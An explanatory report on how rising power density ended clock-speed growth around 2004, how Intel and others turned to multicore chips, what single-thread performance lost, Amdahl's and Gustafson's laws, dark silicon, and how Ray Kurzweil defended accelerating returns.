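Once the voltage stays fixed, the V² term in the formula for switching power stops falling. The table shows what one shrink of k = 1.4 does under three policies. Each number is a multiple of the value before the shrink.

| Quantity | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
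| Voltage squared | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

According to Taur, a high-end processor in 2002 already used between 50 and 100 watts, and he expected chip makers to need expensive packaging very soon to carry the heat away. If a 100-watt chip keeps its size and voltage while its clock speed rises with each shrink, it uses 196 watts after one generation and 384 after two. Dennard and his two colleagues also projected a roughly fourfold rise over two generations. An ordinary desktop computer could not have removed that much heat from a chip about a centimetre across.

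Even at a constant clock speed, the chip produces 1.4 times as much heat per unit of area if the same share of its transistors is switching. To stay within the same heat limit, a designer must lower the frequency, leave more transistors idle at any moment, or make the circuits use less power.

Raising the clock speed of an existing chip also increases its power use disproportionately, because a higher frequency needs a higher voltage. Kim and colleagues simplified the relation between frequency and voltage to a straight line, in which a chip at 90 per cent of its top frequency needs 93 per cent of its top voltage. Its switching power is then 0.9 × 0.93², or 78 per cent of the maximum.

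The same arithmetic makes two slower cores attractive. At half the top frequency, the voltage can fall to 65 per cent of its original level, and a core uses 21 per cent of its former switching power. Two such cores use 42 per cent and, if the work divides evenly, finish it as quickly as one core at full speed. Kim and colleagues warned that doubling the hardware also roughly doubles the number of leaking transistors, which could cancel the saving. But designers already had twice as many transistors with each generation, and a second core was a better use for them than a faster clock.

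### Intel gives up on 4 GHz

Engineers had known about most of this for years. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on an online forum, cites the warning in the 1974 paper and a fuller warning that Dennard and two co-authors published in 1995. The commenter adds that nobody could be sure whether someone would find a way around the problem. According to Kim and colleagues, Intel's chairman, Andrew Grove, named leakage as a limiting factor at a conference in 2002.

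Intel's product plans nevertheless called for faster clocks. According to Neowin's *Intel pushes back date for 4GHz Pentium 4*, Intel's president, Paul Otellini, told financial analysts in 2003 that the Pentium 4 would reach 4 GHz by the end of 2004. In February 2004 Intel introduced its first 90-nanometre Pentium 4 chips, code-named Prescott (Intel, 2004). Prescott had 125 million transistors, compared with 55 million in its predecessor, on a smaller piece of silicon, but its top speed rose from 3.2 GHz to 3.4 GHz.

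On 7 May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a related chip for servers. Both were due in 2005. Intel's spokesman Bill Kircos said dual-core chips were coming along so quickly that it made no sense to have customers adopt Tejas and Jayhawk first (Burt, 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). The engineers moved to the dual-core projects. Another spokesperson called the change "a matter of reprioritizing our resources" (Semiconductor Digest, 2004).

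Kircos denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties had played any part in the decision. IT World Canada included his denial alongside reports that both chips used even more power than Prescott. The Register (2004) suggested that Prescott's heat and power problems might well have convinced Intel to change course, and R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* also linked the decision to power consumption in the 90-nanometre process. The industry analyst Nathan Brookwood wondered whether Intel had sped up its multicore plans because that technology was looking better "or because the other path was looking worse".

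Ten days after the cancellation, MacDailyNews' *Intel hits 'thermal wall' with inefficient microprocessors* (2004) quoted a *New York Times* report by John Markoff, who wrote that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". That acknowledgment is hard to reconcile with Kircos's denial, unless he meant only that Intel could have manufactured the chips.

Intel still planned a 4 GHz version of the existing Pentium 4, but on 29 July it told computer makers that the chip would arrive in the first quarter of 2005 instead of late 2004. Its fastest model at the time ran at 3.6 GHz, according to an Associated Press report carried by News On 6 (2004). Intel said it could not make enough of the faster chips in time, and Kircos again said that design and manufacturing were not to blame.

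On 14 October Intel cancelled the 4 GHz chip, leaving a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 as its fastest for the foreseeable future. Instead of raising the clock speed, Intel planned to double the chip's cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor, from one to two megabytes, and it moved resources to dual-core designs due in 2005. According to Semiconductor Digest, a spokesman told Reuters only that "it's the right decision", while an analyst in the same report suggested power and heat as the cause. The same month, Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, apologized for the cancellation in front of about 4,000 people at a conference.

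Jeff Austin, a marketing manager at Intel, gave the most informative explanation. "It was not that we couldn't get there," he said in Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*, adding that beyond a certain speed the trade-off between performance and power became poor. This agrees with the physics and mostly reconciles the two sets of reasons, since heat explains why Intel chose the priorities it described. Intel could make a 4 GHz chip, but the last few hundred megahertz used too much power, and the same engineers and transistors would produce more in a dual-core design. Heat may not have been the only cause, since unnamed sources also told Tom's Hardware that Intel had trouble manufacturing the chip.

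Intel, AMD and Sun Microsystems reached the problem at different clock speeds, and all three turned to multicore processors. Intel's rival AMD said in October 2004 that it would keep raising its clock speeds, which seems to count against a general limit, but it had room to do so because it had never pushed them as far as Intel. Its newest chip beat Intel's best in many tests while running at only 2.6 GHz, because it did more work in each cycle. AMD was also preparing dual-core processors. Sun, which made processors for its own servers, had scrapped a planned chip in favour of a multicore design a month before Intel dropped Tejas.

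### "The Free Lunch Is Over"

The move to several cores shifted much of the work of making programs faster from chip designers to programmers. Herb Sutter, a Microsoft software architect who chaired the standards committee for the C++ programming language, made this point in December 2004 in *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004). He argued that programmers had grown used to getting speed for free, since any program ran faster on next year's processor without changes. The programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* printed the essay in March 2005.

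Sutter attributed the free gains to faster clocks, more work per cycle and larger caches, all of which speed up an ordinary program that carries out one sequence of instructions. He expected the next gains to come from larger caches, multicore chips and hyperthreading, which lets one core work on two or more sequences at once. Of these, only larger caches would help most existing programs. They would help because fetching data from main memory often took 10 to 50 times as long as fetching it from the cache.

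Sutter was cautious about the alternatives to higher clock speeds. Observers credited hyperthreading with a gain of 5 to 15 per cent on suitable, reasonably well-written programs, and up to 40 per cent in ideal conditions. Two 3 GHz cores do not equal a 6 GHz processor, because they spend time coordinating and often wait for each other. A program with a single sequence of instructions can use only one core, though the second might still help by running other software, such as spyware, that was slowing down the first.

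To benefit from new chips, programmers would have to write concurrent programs, which divide their work into parts that run at the same time. Sutter compared the scale of the change to the adoption of object-oriented programming, which changed how programmers structure large programs and took from the late 1960s to the 1990s to become standard. He expected difficulty because some problems cannot be divided and concurrent programs are hard to write correctly. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, agreed that concurrency would require major changes and noted that mainstream developers had been able to ignore it for 30 years.

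Sutter thought Moore's law still held. His graph of Intel's processors showed transistor counts still climbing after clock speeds flattened, and he expected the total output of processors to keep growing for some years. A programmer who could use every core would still see exponential improvement.

### Clock speeds then and now

Sutter dated the slowdown to early 2003, when Intel's fastest chips began to fall behind the earlier trend. Intel had reached 2 GHz in August 2001, and he calculated that the trend would have produced a 10 GHz chip by early 2005. That would have been a fivefold rise in three and a half years, or one doubling every 18 months.

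The shortfall is smaller when measured against the longer record. Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, started from the 5 MHz processor that Intel introduced in 1979. Between that chip and the 2 GHz chip of 2001, clock speeds doubled about every two and a half years. At that slower rate, Intel would have reached about 4.7 GHz by October 2004, so 3.8 GHz was only about a fifth below the long-run trend. Someone looking at clock speeds alone that autumn could reasonably have taken the cancellation for a temporary delay. Intel's spokespeople said 4 GHz chips would still come one day, and The Register, in *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium*, expected one in 2006.

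Clock speeds have risen only slowly in the two decades since. In 2026 the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts on a few of their cores. That is about 60 per cent above the clock speed of the Pentium 4 in 2004. If clock speeds had kept doubling every two and a half years from 2001, they would now be around 2,000 GHz.

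## How much speed was lost, and did multicore processors make up for it?

After clock speeds stalled, designers kept raising the number of instructions a core completes in each cycle, so ordinary programs kept getting faster, but at less than half the old rate.

### The break in single-thread performance

Engineers compare processors by timing them on a standard set of programs. The best-known set comes from an industry body, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), and its integer programs include a file compressor, a compiler and a chess engine. John Hennessy and David Patterson, who won the 2017 Turing Award for work on processor design, have long used SPEC scores to chart how many times faster the best processors are than the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s. Because SPEC has replaced its programs several times, Hennessy and Patterson link old scores to new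 ones through machines that ran both versions.

The latest chart is in Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis's *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of their textbook *Computer Architecture*. They divide the record into five periods. The doubling times in the table follow from their growth rates.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
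| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | just under 12% | 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years |

From 1986 to 2003, speed doubled every 20 months, the same pace that Moore found when he plotted the performance of Intel's processors.

*A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) put the most recent growth at only 3 per cent a year and labelled it "End of the Line". The newer chart, which has scores up to about 2022, shows 9 per cent instead. At that rate performance doubles in eight years rather than 23, so growth in single-thread performance has slowed badly but hasn't stopped.

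The US National Research Council's report *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found the same break in SPEC scores, with performance growing by more than 50 per cent a year until about 2004 and more slowly since. It concluded from manufacturers' published plans, and from private conversations with them, that the slowdown was not an anomaly.

Clock speed explains only part of the slowdown. Designers were also running out of instructions that a core could usefully work on at once. About one instruction in four is a branch, where the program's next step depends on a result the core may not have yet. The core predicts the result and continues, then discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Hennessy and Patterson describe a core with 60 instructions under way, about 15 of them branches. To get all 15 right nine times out of ten, the core has to predict each one correctly 99.3 per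 cent of the time, because 0.993^15 is about 0.9. Few ordinary programs are that predictable. On one Intel processor, wrong predictions wasted an average of 19 per cent of the instructions in SPEC's integer programs.

Peak figures don't show this waste. The National Research Council committee noted that IBM's Power 7 could complete at most six instructions per cycle, but that sophisticated cores like it averaged slightly more than one on many programs.

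*CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) describes a Stanford University database of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. Single-core performance in the database kept rising with each new design between 2005 and 2011, even after adjusting for differences in clock speed and cache size. Designers achieved this partly by adding execution units and moving the circuits that control memory onto the processor.

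They also explained why the published scores make single cores look better than they are. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions, can sometimes split a program among several cores automatically, and many modern "single-core" scores come from tests that use this feature. Compilers have also become very good at particular tests. Scores on one SPEC program, Libquantum, rose 18-fold on the same Intel design with no hardware changes. The growth rates since 2007 are therefore probably too high for a single core, though the scores alone don't show by how much.

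### How far short of the old trend is a 2026 processor?

The growth rates give a rough answer, if the 9 per cent a year has continued since the chart ended:

actual growth, 2003–2026 ≈ 1.23^8 × 1.12^4 × 1.09^11 ≈ 21

growth at the old rate = 1.52^23 ≈ 15,200

On a single thread, a 2026 processor is about 700 times slower than it would have been if the old trend had continued. It is about as fast as processors would have been in 2010 on that trend.

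The individual scores support the estimate of actual growth. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2012), an earlier edition of the same chapter, gives an Intel processor from about 2003 a score of 6,043 times the VAX. The highest score in the newest edition is 88,833, or 14.7 times as much, close to the factor of 15 that the growth rates imply by 2022.

The 15,200 figure is far less certain, because it depends on which trend is extended. Hennessy and colleagues attribute growth of about 35 per cent a year before 2003 to better chip technology, and the rest of the 52 per cent to better processor design. Extending the 35 per cent trend, or the 25 per cent trend from before 1986, gives a very different gap.

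| Trend extended from 2003 | Growth by 2026 | Shortfall of a 2026 processor |
|---|---|---|
| 52% a year | 15,200-fold | about 700-fold |
| 35% a year | 990-fold | about 47-fold |
| 25% a year | 170-fold | about 8-fold |

Part of the 52 per cent came from improvements that designers could make only once, which is a good reason not to extend it. In his 2019 talk *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, Hennessy estimated that processors had gone from needing 4 to 10 cycles per instruction to completing four or more instructions per cycle, a gain of 10 to 20 times. To repeat that gain, a core would have to complete at least 40 instructions per cycle, and programs don't have that many independent instructions available at once.

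Physics would also have stopped the trend. Had clock speeds kept rising at their long-run rate, they would now be around 2,000 GHz, and light travels only 0.15 millimetres in one clock cycle at that frequency. A signal could not cross even a small core in that time. The 700-fold shortfall is therefore the error a forecaster would have made in 2003 by extending the curve, rather than speed that engineers could have delivered.

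### Transistor counts kept rising

Growth in the number of transistors per chip did not slow in 2004. Danowitz and colleagues found that the number had grown 16,000-fold in the 25 years since Intel's 80386 processor of 1985. That is one doubling every 21 months, which matches Moore's own count for the decades after 1975. In 2011 the National Research Council committee still said transistor counts were doubling every 18 to 24 months.

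Growth in transistor counts slowed later. Hennessy and colleagues start from the 1.17 billion transistors of Intel's newest processor in an edition of their book from around 2010. Doubling every two years would have produced 105.9 billion by 2022. Apple's M2, a processor of that year, has 20 billion, about a fifth as many. Between those two chips, the count doubled roughly every three years, within the three to four years that Moore had suggested in March 2005. The comparison is a little harsh, since Apple designed the M2 for laptops and larger chips were on sale.

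Hennessy and Patterson judged in 2019 that the slowdown had begun around 2000 and that by 2018 the industry was behind Moore's prediction by a factor of 15. They compared Intel's processors with Moore's 1975 line, so the gap they measured covers a different period from the textbook's. A start around 2000 is hard to reconcile with the steady growth to 2010 in the Stanford database. On either account, though, manufacturers had many more transistors to use each year while clock speeds stayed flat.

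Chipmakers could have used those transistors for one larger core, but the performance gain would have been poor. By a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, a core's performance grows with the square root of its complexity, so a core with twice the transistors is about 1.4 times as fast. Danowitz and colleagues fitted a curve to their own data, adjusted for manufacturing technology, and found a smaller gain, about 1.3 times. Two copies of the original core use the same number of transistors as the larger core and can do twice the work of one, if there is work for both.

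Manufacturers therefore added cores. By Hennessy's estimate, processors became about a million times faster in total output over 40 years. Clock speed rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, a factor of about 1,300, or a little over ten doublings. The move from one core to as many as 32 contributed another factor of 32, or five doublings.

### Amdahl's law

The 32-fold gain from multicore processors is the maximum for 32 cores. A program's actual gain depends on how much of its work the cores can do in parallel. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument in 1967, long before multicore chips existed.

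Let p be the share of a program's running time on one core that n cores could divide evenly among themselves. The remaining 1 − p has to run on a single core. With n cores, the shared part shrinks to p/n and the rest takes as long as before, so the speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one core, and 95 minutes of that work can be split among several cores. Sixteen cores finish the split part in about 6 minutes. The other 5 minutes don't change, so the job takes about 11 minutes and runs 9.1 times as fast. Adding more cores can't shorten those 5 minutes, so the job can never run more than 20 times as fast. If only half the work can be split, sixteen cores take about 53 minutes, which is 1.9 times as fast.

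| Share of work that cores can divide | 4 cores | 16 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 100 |

Real programs fall short of the formula's speedup because cores lose time coordinating, and waiting cores still use power. For a program with 99 per cent of its work shareable among 64 cores, Hennessy and Patterson put the speedup at about 35, slightly below the formula's 39, and conclude that the processor wastes about 45 per cent of its energy.

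By the same formula, returning to the trend of 1986 to 2003 would take a 700-fold speedup, which is possible only if cores can share more than 99.86 per cent of a program's work, however many cores there are. If they could share 99.9 per cent, the speedup would require about 2,300 cores.

Leiserson and colleagues compared extra cores with other ways to make a program faster, in an experiment that Hennessy and Patterson retell. They started with a short Python program that multiplied two matrices, or grids of numbers, a task that divides very well among cores. Python is popular and convenient but slow, and rewriting the program in C, a language closer to the hardware, made it 47 times as fast. Spreading the work over many cores then multiplied the speed by about 8. Rearranging the data to suit the cache gave a further factor of 18, and using instructions that handle 16 numbers at a time gave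 another factor of 9. The final version ran more than 62,000 times as fast as the original, and the extra cores contributed the smallest of the four gains.

Hennessy and Patterson think such rewriting could make many programs 100 to 1,000 times faster. That gain would be comparable to the whole shortfall since 2003. But each program can gain this way only once, and someone has to rewrite it, whereas faster clocks used to speed up every program every year.

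### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that people with bigger computers usually run bigger jobs, and that processors can share most of the added work. A weather forecaster who goes from one core to 16 may prefer to produce a more detailed forecast by the usual deadline than to produce the old forecast in a fraction of the time.

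Let q be the share of its time that the machine with n cores spends on shared work. One core would need n times as long for that part, so the speedup is

S = (1 − q) + qn

With 16 cores and q = 0.95, the speedup is 15.25, compared with 9.1 in the earlier example. The two formulas agree once p and q refer to the same job. If the larger job takes an hour on 16 cores, one core works alone for 3 minutes and all 16 share the work for the other 57. A single core would need the same 3 minutes plus 16 times 57 minutes, or 15.25 hours. The shareable part is 99.7 per cent of that single-core time, and Amdahl's formula with p = 0.997 also gives about 15.25.

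Gustafson's reply is good for scientists, who can nearly always use a finer simulation, but it doesn't help someone who wants the same answer sooner, such as a person waiting for a program to open.

### Dark silicon

Adding cores also ran into the heat problem that had stalled clock speeds. Each time transistors shrink at a fixed voltage and clock speed, power per unit of area rises about 1.4 times. A chip already at its power limit can therefore run only about 71 per cent of its transistors at once after one shrink, and about 51 per cent after two. Engineers call the part that must stay off "dark silicon".

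Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) made a much more careful estimate in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* by combining three models. The first projected how transistors would improve over the next five generations, using an optimistic and a conservative forecast. The second used measurements from more than 150 processors to work out the best performance a single core could offer for a given area and power. The third combined such cores into multicore chips, some with a few large cores and others with many small ones like a graphics processor's. For each program in PARSEC, a set of tests written for parallel machines, they searched for the fastest chip within fixed limits on area and power.

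"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" (2011) projected that even the best designs would fall short of the industry's usual doubling of performance with each generation. By 2024, the average speedup would be only 7.9 times, when five doublings would give 32. The abstract calls this a "nearly 24-fold gap", but that number comes from subtracting 7.9 from 32, and chips would be about four times slower than the target, or two doublings behind. In the 22-nanometre generation, then a year away, 21 per cent of the chip would have to stay powered off, and at 8 nanometres more than half would.

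The dark shares depend heavily on the assumptions. In another version of the abstract, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues give dark shares of 25 per cent and more than 70 per cent, with the same 7.9-fold speedup. A follow-up article, *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, puts the dark share at up to half within three generations and names slower or simpler cores as alternatives to dark ones. Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), at Purdue University, went further and argued that *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*.

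Manufacturers ended up mixing these options. Hennessy and Patterson describe processors that lower their clock speed, switch off idle cores and give the spare power to the busy ones. This is why a desktop processor reaches its advertised top speed only when few of its cores are working. Designers also devoted part of the chip to circuits that are off much of the time but are worth including because they do one kind of computation very efficiently.

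The forecast of a 7.9-fold speedup is harder to check, because the industry did not keep to the study's fixed power limit. Around 2011, engineers considered about 130 watts the most they could cool efficiently on one chip. AMD's largest server processor of 2024 has 192 cores and draws up to 500 watts. Such a chip can exceed the forecast on work that divides well among cores, but this is partly because it uses nearly four times the power. Laptops and phones could not increase power this much because, as Hennessy and Patterson point out, nobody wants to carry bulky cooling equipment for a phone. The study was right that adding cores would not restore the old doubling at constant power, but its estimate of how much of a chip would sit unused was less reliable.

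### Which work recovered

In 2011 it was reasonable to fear that the losses would be widespread. The National Academies, which published the National Research Council's study, warned that it would be "game over" for growth in computing performance unless researchers pursued the study's recommendations on parallel computing. They added that there was no guarantee parallel programming would ever be as easy as sequential programming.

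The National Research Council committee also discussed Kurzweil by name, accepting that performance had grown exponentially throughout the 20th century but considering his exact numbers open to debate. It wrote that optimists expected his trend to continue, while pessimists worried that both silicon technology and programs with a single sequence of instructions were reaching their limits. The committee saw its task as proving the optimists right. It treated the stall as a serious threat to the trend, but not as proof that the trend was over.

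Work made up of many separate tasks recovered the most speed. A web company answers millions of mostly unrelated requests, so nearly all of its work can run in parallel (p is close to 1) and each added core does nearly a full core's work. The committee noted that such a company does better with many slower processors than with a few fast ones, because the slower ones handle more requests for the same power. The company can also spread the requests over more machines, and some data centres now hold 50,000 servers.

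Weather models, computer graphics, neural network training and other large calculations on grids of numbers also recovered, for the reason Gustafson gave. Much of this work has since moved from multicore processors to graphics processors.

Many programs on personal computers fall in between. If cores can share 90 per cent of a program's work, 16 of them make it 6.4 times as fast, a gain that would have taken less than five years under the old trend. Adding cores beyond 16 brings very little further speed.

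Programs in which each step needs the result of the one before never recovered the lost speed, because they benefit only from improvements in single-core performance, which now grows by 9 per cent a year at best. However, Kurzweil's thesis is about operations per second per dollar, a measure that includes all 16 cores of a 16-core processor whether or not a particular program can use them.

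## How did Ray Kurzweil defend accelerating returns against the end of Moore's law?

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would "die a dignified death no later than the year 2019", when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He didn't expect this to slow computing down, because he thought Moore's law described only one hardware technology and that another would take over. The essay appeared more than three years before Intel gave up on its 4 GHz chip, so he did not invent the argument to explain away the clock-speed stall.

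### Five paradigms

Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean a hardware technology for computing, and he counts five since 1890. The starting dates in the table are approximate because each technology overlapped with the next.

| Paradigm | In computing from about | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical machines | 1890 | Punched-card machines for the 1890 US census |
| Relays | 1940 | A British machine for breaking German codes |
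| Vacuum tubes | 1943 | The computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election in 1952 |
| Transistors | Late 1950s | Computers for the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | 1960s | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes. A vacuum tube controls a current inside an airless glass bulb and has no moving parts, so it switches much faster. In *Turing's Prophecy*, the text of a 1995 speech, Kurzweil (2001) says that a British codebreaking machine with 2,000 tubes was 1,500 times as fast as its relay-based predecessor.

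Each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the technology reaches its limits. If a new S-curve begins to climb as the old one flattens, the combined curve can keep rising exponentially. Kurzweil's favourite example is the vacuum tube. Manufacturers kept shrinking tubes until they could not make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. Engineers then turned to the transistor, which until then had been a niche product for radios.

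Kurzweil (2006) said that the end of one paradigm creates pressure to research the next. A company has little reason to pay for a risky alternative while an old technology is still improving quickly, but the alternative looks better as that improvement slows. In a piece on Edge, he wrote that flat chips would reach their limits in 10 to 15 years and that dozens of projects to develop a successor were already under way. He had said in 2000 that there were at least twenty candidate technologies, though nobody could tell which would succeed.

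In Kurzweil's view, a forecast that Moore's law will end is no threat to accelerating returns, and an early warning even helps because it gives researchers time to prepare. He pointed out in 2006 that the first forecasts had predicted the end for 2002, and that Intel was by then predicting it for 2022.

### The model behind the argument

Kurzweil also offered a general reason why technology should grow exponentially: engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next. They design new chips, for example, on computers that contain the old ones. In a sidebar to the 2001 essay, he turned this idea into a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing speed that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

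V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth, and V grows with it. Next, Kurzweil adds the total spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially:

dW/dt = bNV = abNW

Knowledge now grows at the rate abN, which rises with spending, so V speeds up. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. The final formula in his sidebar contains a slip, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but his equations do lead to double exponential growth.

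The model contains no paradigms or physical limits, and each addition to knowledge adds the same amount of speed. Kurzweil thought this conservative, because independent improvements multiply each other's effects. But if ideas become less useful as the easy ones run out, so that engineers need four times the knowledge to double the speed, V is proportional to the square root of W. With constant spending, V then grows only in a straight line. With exponentially growing spending, V grows exponentially at the same rate as the spending, but its growth rate no longer rises. The model therefore can't show whether returns accelerate, because that depends on how much knowledge each further gain requires, which Kurzweil assumed.

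Kurzweil discussed the objection that exponential growth exhausts its resources, as when rabbits reach a new habitat and multiply until they run out of food. He replied that technology draws on two practically unlimited resources, the better tools that each stage provides and human ingenuity working in changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy set a final limit to computation, but he placed that limit beyond the 21st century. Processors in 2004 were instead limited by how fast heat could be carried away from a small piece of silicon.

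### The sixth paradigm

In 2001, Kurzweil called it "obvious" that the next paradigm would use the third dimension. A chip is nearly flat, with one layer of transistors under many layers of wiring, while the brain's connections run in all three dimensions. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected Moore's law to reach the end of its S-curve before 2020 and named "three-dimensional molecular computing" as its successor.

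Kurzweil's list of candidates in 2001 included carbon nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon chips, quantum computing, and computing with light, crystals or DNA. In the 2005 book he still considered nanotubes the most promising. They are about a nanometre across and potentially very fast. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, had run a nanotube circuit at 2.5 GHz and thought 1,000 GHz was possible in theory. A small company called Nantero had made a wafer with ten billion nanotube junctions, using ordinary chip-making equipment to remove the misaligned tubes. Some nanotubes always conduct, which makes them useless as switches, but a group at Berkeley and Stanford had automated the process of sorting them out.

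He was more cautious about several other candidates. DNA and optical computers perform the same operation on many pieces of data at once, so he expected them to have only specialized uses. He thought the same of quantum computers, which then had about ten qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. Moore had likewise said in 2003 that such methods suit only narrow problems, so the two disagreed mainly about nanotubes and other molecular devices.

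Much of Kurzweil's evidence came from laboratory demonstrations, some of which proved unreliable. eWeek's *Internet Insight* (2002) quoted him on "major strides" in nanotube circuits and added that Lucent Technologies and IBM had made molecular-scale computing elements. The Lucent result was probably the single-molecule transistor that Jan Hendrik Schön had announced the year before at Bell Labs, Lucent's research arm. Five months after the article appeared, an investigating committee found that Schön had fabricated data.

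In a talk printed in late 2007, Kurzweil (2007) said that a nanotube circuit was due on the market the following year and that Intel's engineers were "quite confident" of three-dimensional molecular computing. Nearly two decades later, nanotubes have not replaced silicon in processors or mainstream memory.

### What he said about clock speed and parallel computing

Faster circuits were an important part of Kurzweil's explanation of past growth. In 2001 he wrote that every 24 months chip makers fit twice as many transistors on a chip and the circuits also run twice as fast, quadrupling computing power. That is one doubling a year, with half of the doublings coming from speed. He attributed the extra speed to electrons having less distance to travel, but in the 1990s part of it had come from deeper pipelines, which designers could not keep deepening indefinitely.

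Kurzweil's 2005 book gives more precise figures, which show how much the falling cost of computing depended on clock speed. The average price of a transistor halved every 1.6 years. The cost of one transistor cycle, which also takes into account how often a transistor can switch each second, halved every 1.1 years. If clock speed stops rising while transistors keep getting cheaper at the old rate, the cost per cycle halves only every 1.6 years. Over ten years it then falls by a factor of about 76 instead of about 545, a sevenfold difference.

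In the 2007 talk, Kurzweil repeated the 1.1-year figure and said transistors had become faster "pretty smoothly" as they shrank. Individual transistors were still getting faster, but chipmakers could no longer raise processor clock speeds to match, and his measure did not capture this gap.

Kurzweil's better answer to the stall was parallel computing, which he had proposed before the stall began. On Edge, he described the sixth paradigm as "massively parallel computing in three dimensions", with the brain as his model. He estimated that each connection between neurons performs only about 200 calculations a second, but that 100 trillion connections together perform 20 million billion. A computer built on that principle would not need a faster clock. He also said in 2001 that progress should be measured by computing speed per dollar, which counts parallel processing and other design improvements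 as well as smaller transistors.

The stall did not make Kurzweil lower his forecast. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that a dollar bought a billion times as much computing as in his student days and that "we'll do it again in the next 25 years". A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so he was predicting a doubling every ten months.

### Intel's version of the argument

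Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, gave Kurzweil's forecast some support in two talks in 2008. At Intel's developer conference in San Francisco in August, he said that the singularity "might be only a few decades away", according to *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008). *Meme that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence gathers support*, a post by Jim on the Foresight Institute's website, reproduces CNET's account of the same talk. Of the technologies Rattner demonstrated, only chips that communicate with light had much to do with faster computing. The others were wireless power, robots with new senses, a direct interface to the brain, and materials that change shape.

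According to Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, he described a series of advances at the Singularity Summit in San Jose in October that would probably keep Moore's law going until at least 2020, and listed ideas for extending it further.

Such a forecast assumes that engineers can change a transistor's materials and structure while the number of transistors continues to grow. Intel had done this the year before, replacing the insulator and the gate in its newest chips. Kurzweil thought that Moore's law would end and computing would keep advancing without it, whereas the industry's view was that Moore's law itself could continue with different transistors.

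As an Intel executive, Rattner had an interest in telling developers that progress would continue, but he also knew what the company was working on. His forecast was half right, since transistor counts were still rising in 2020 but no longer doubled every two years.

### Replies to critics

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) defended his record at length by reviewing the forecasts for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), starting with those about computers. One of these was that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. In a reply to a blogger earlier in 2010, he counted it as fulfilled because manufacturers were already stacking circuits vertically, though he admitted that the trend had only begun.

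IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* objects to predictions loose enough to come true in this way. Its example is Kurzweil's 2005 statement that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that people would carry small devices, that was already true of many in his audience. The term "three-dimensional chip" is similarly loose. It can mean a few memory chips glued in a stack or a solid block of molecular circuits, and only the block would provide the growth Kurzweil predicted.

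In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that one way to get that software, a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, is unlikely to arrive by 2045. This objection would hold even if Kurzweil were right about hardware. He had conceded part of it in 2001, when he said that human-level intelligence requires enough hardware but that hardware alone does not guarantee it.

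Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay. He said he had written the 2005 book to answer his critics, including those who argued that Moore's law would end. He also accused Allen of confusing a single paradigm with the long-term trend, and said that chip makers had already taken their first steps into the sixth paradigm with three-dimensional transistors and memory chips. These devices were silicon, and Kurzweil had broadened the sixth paradigm from "three-dimensional molecular computing" to three-dimensional computing in any material. He did not invent the change for this reply, since three-dimensional silicon had been on his list since 2001, but it made the forecast much easier to fulfil.

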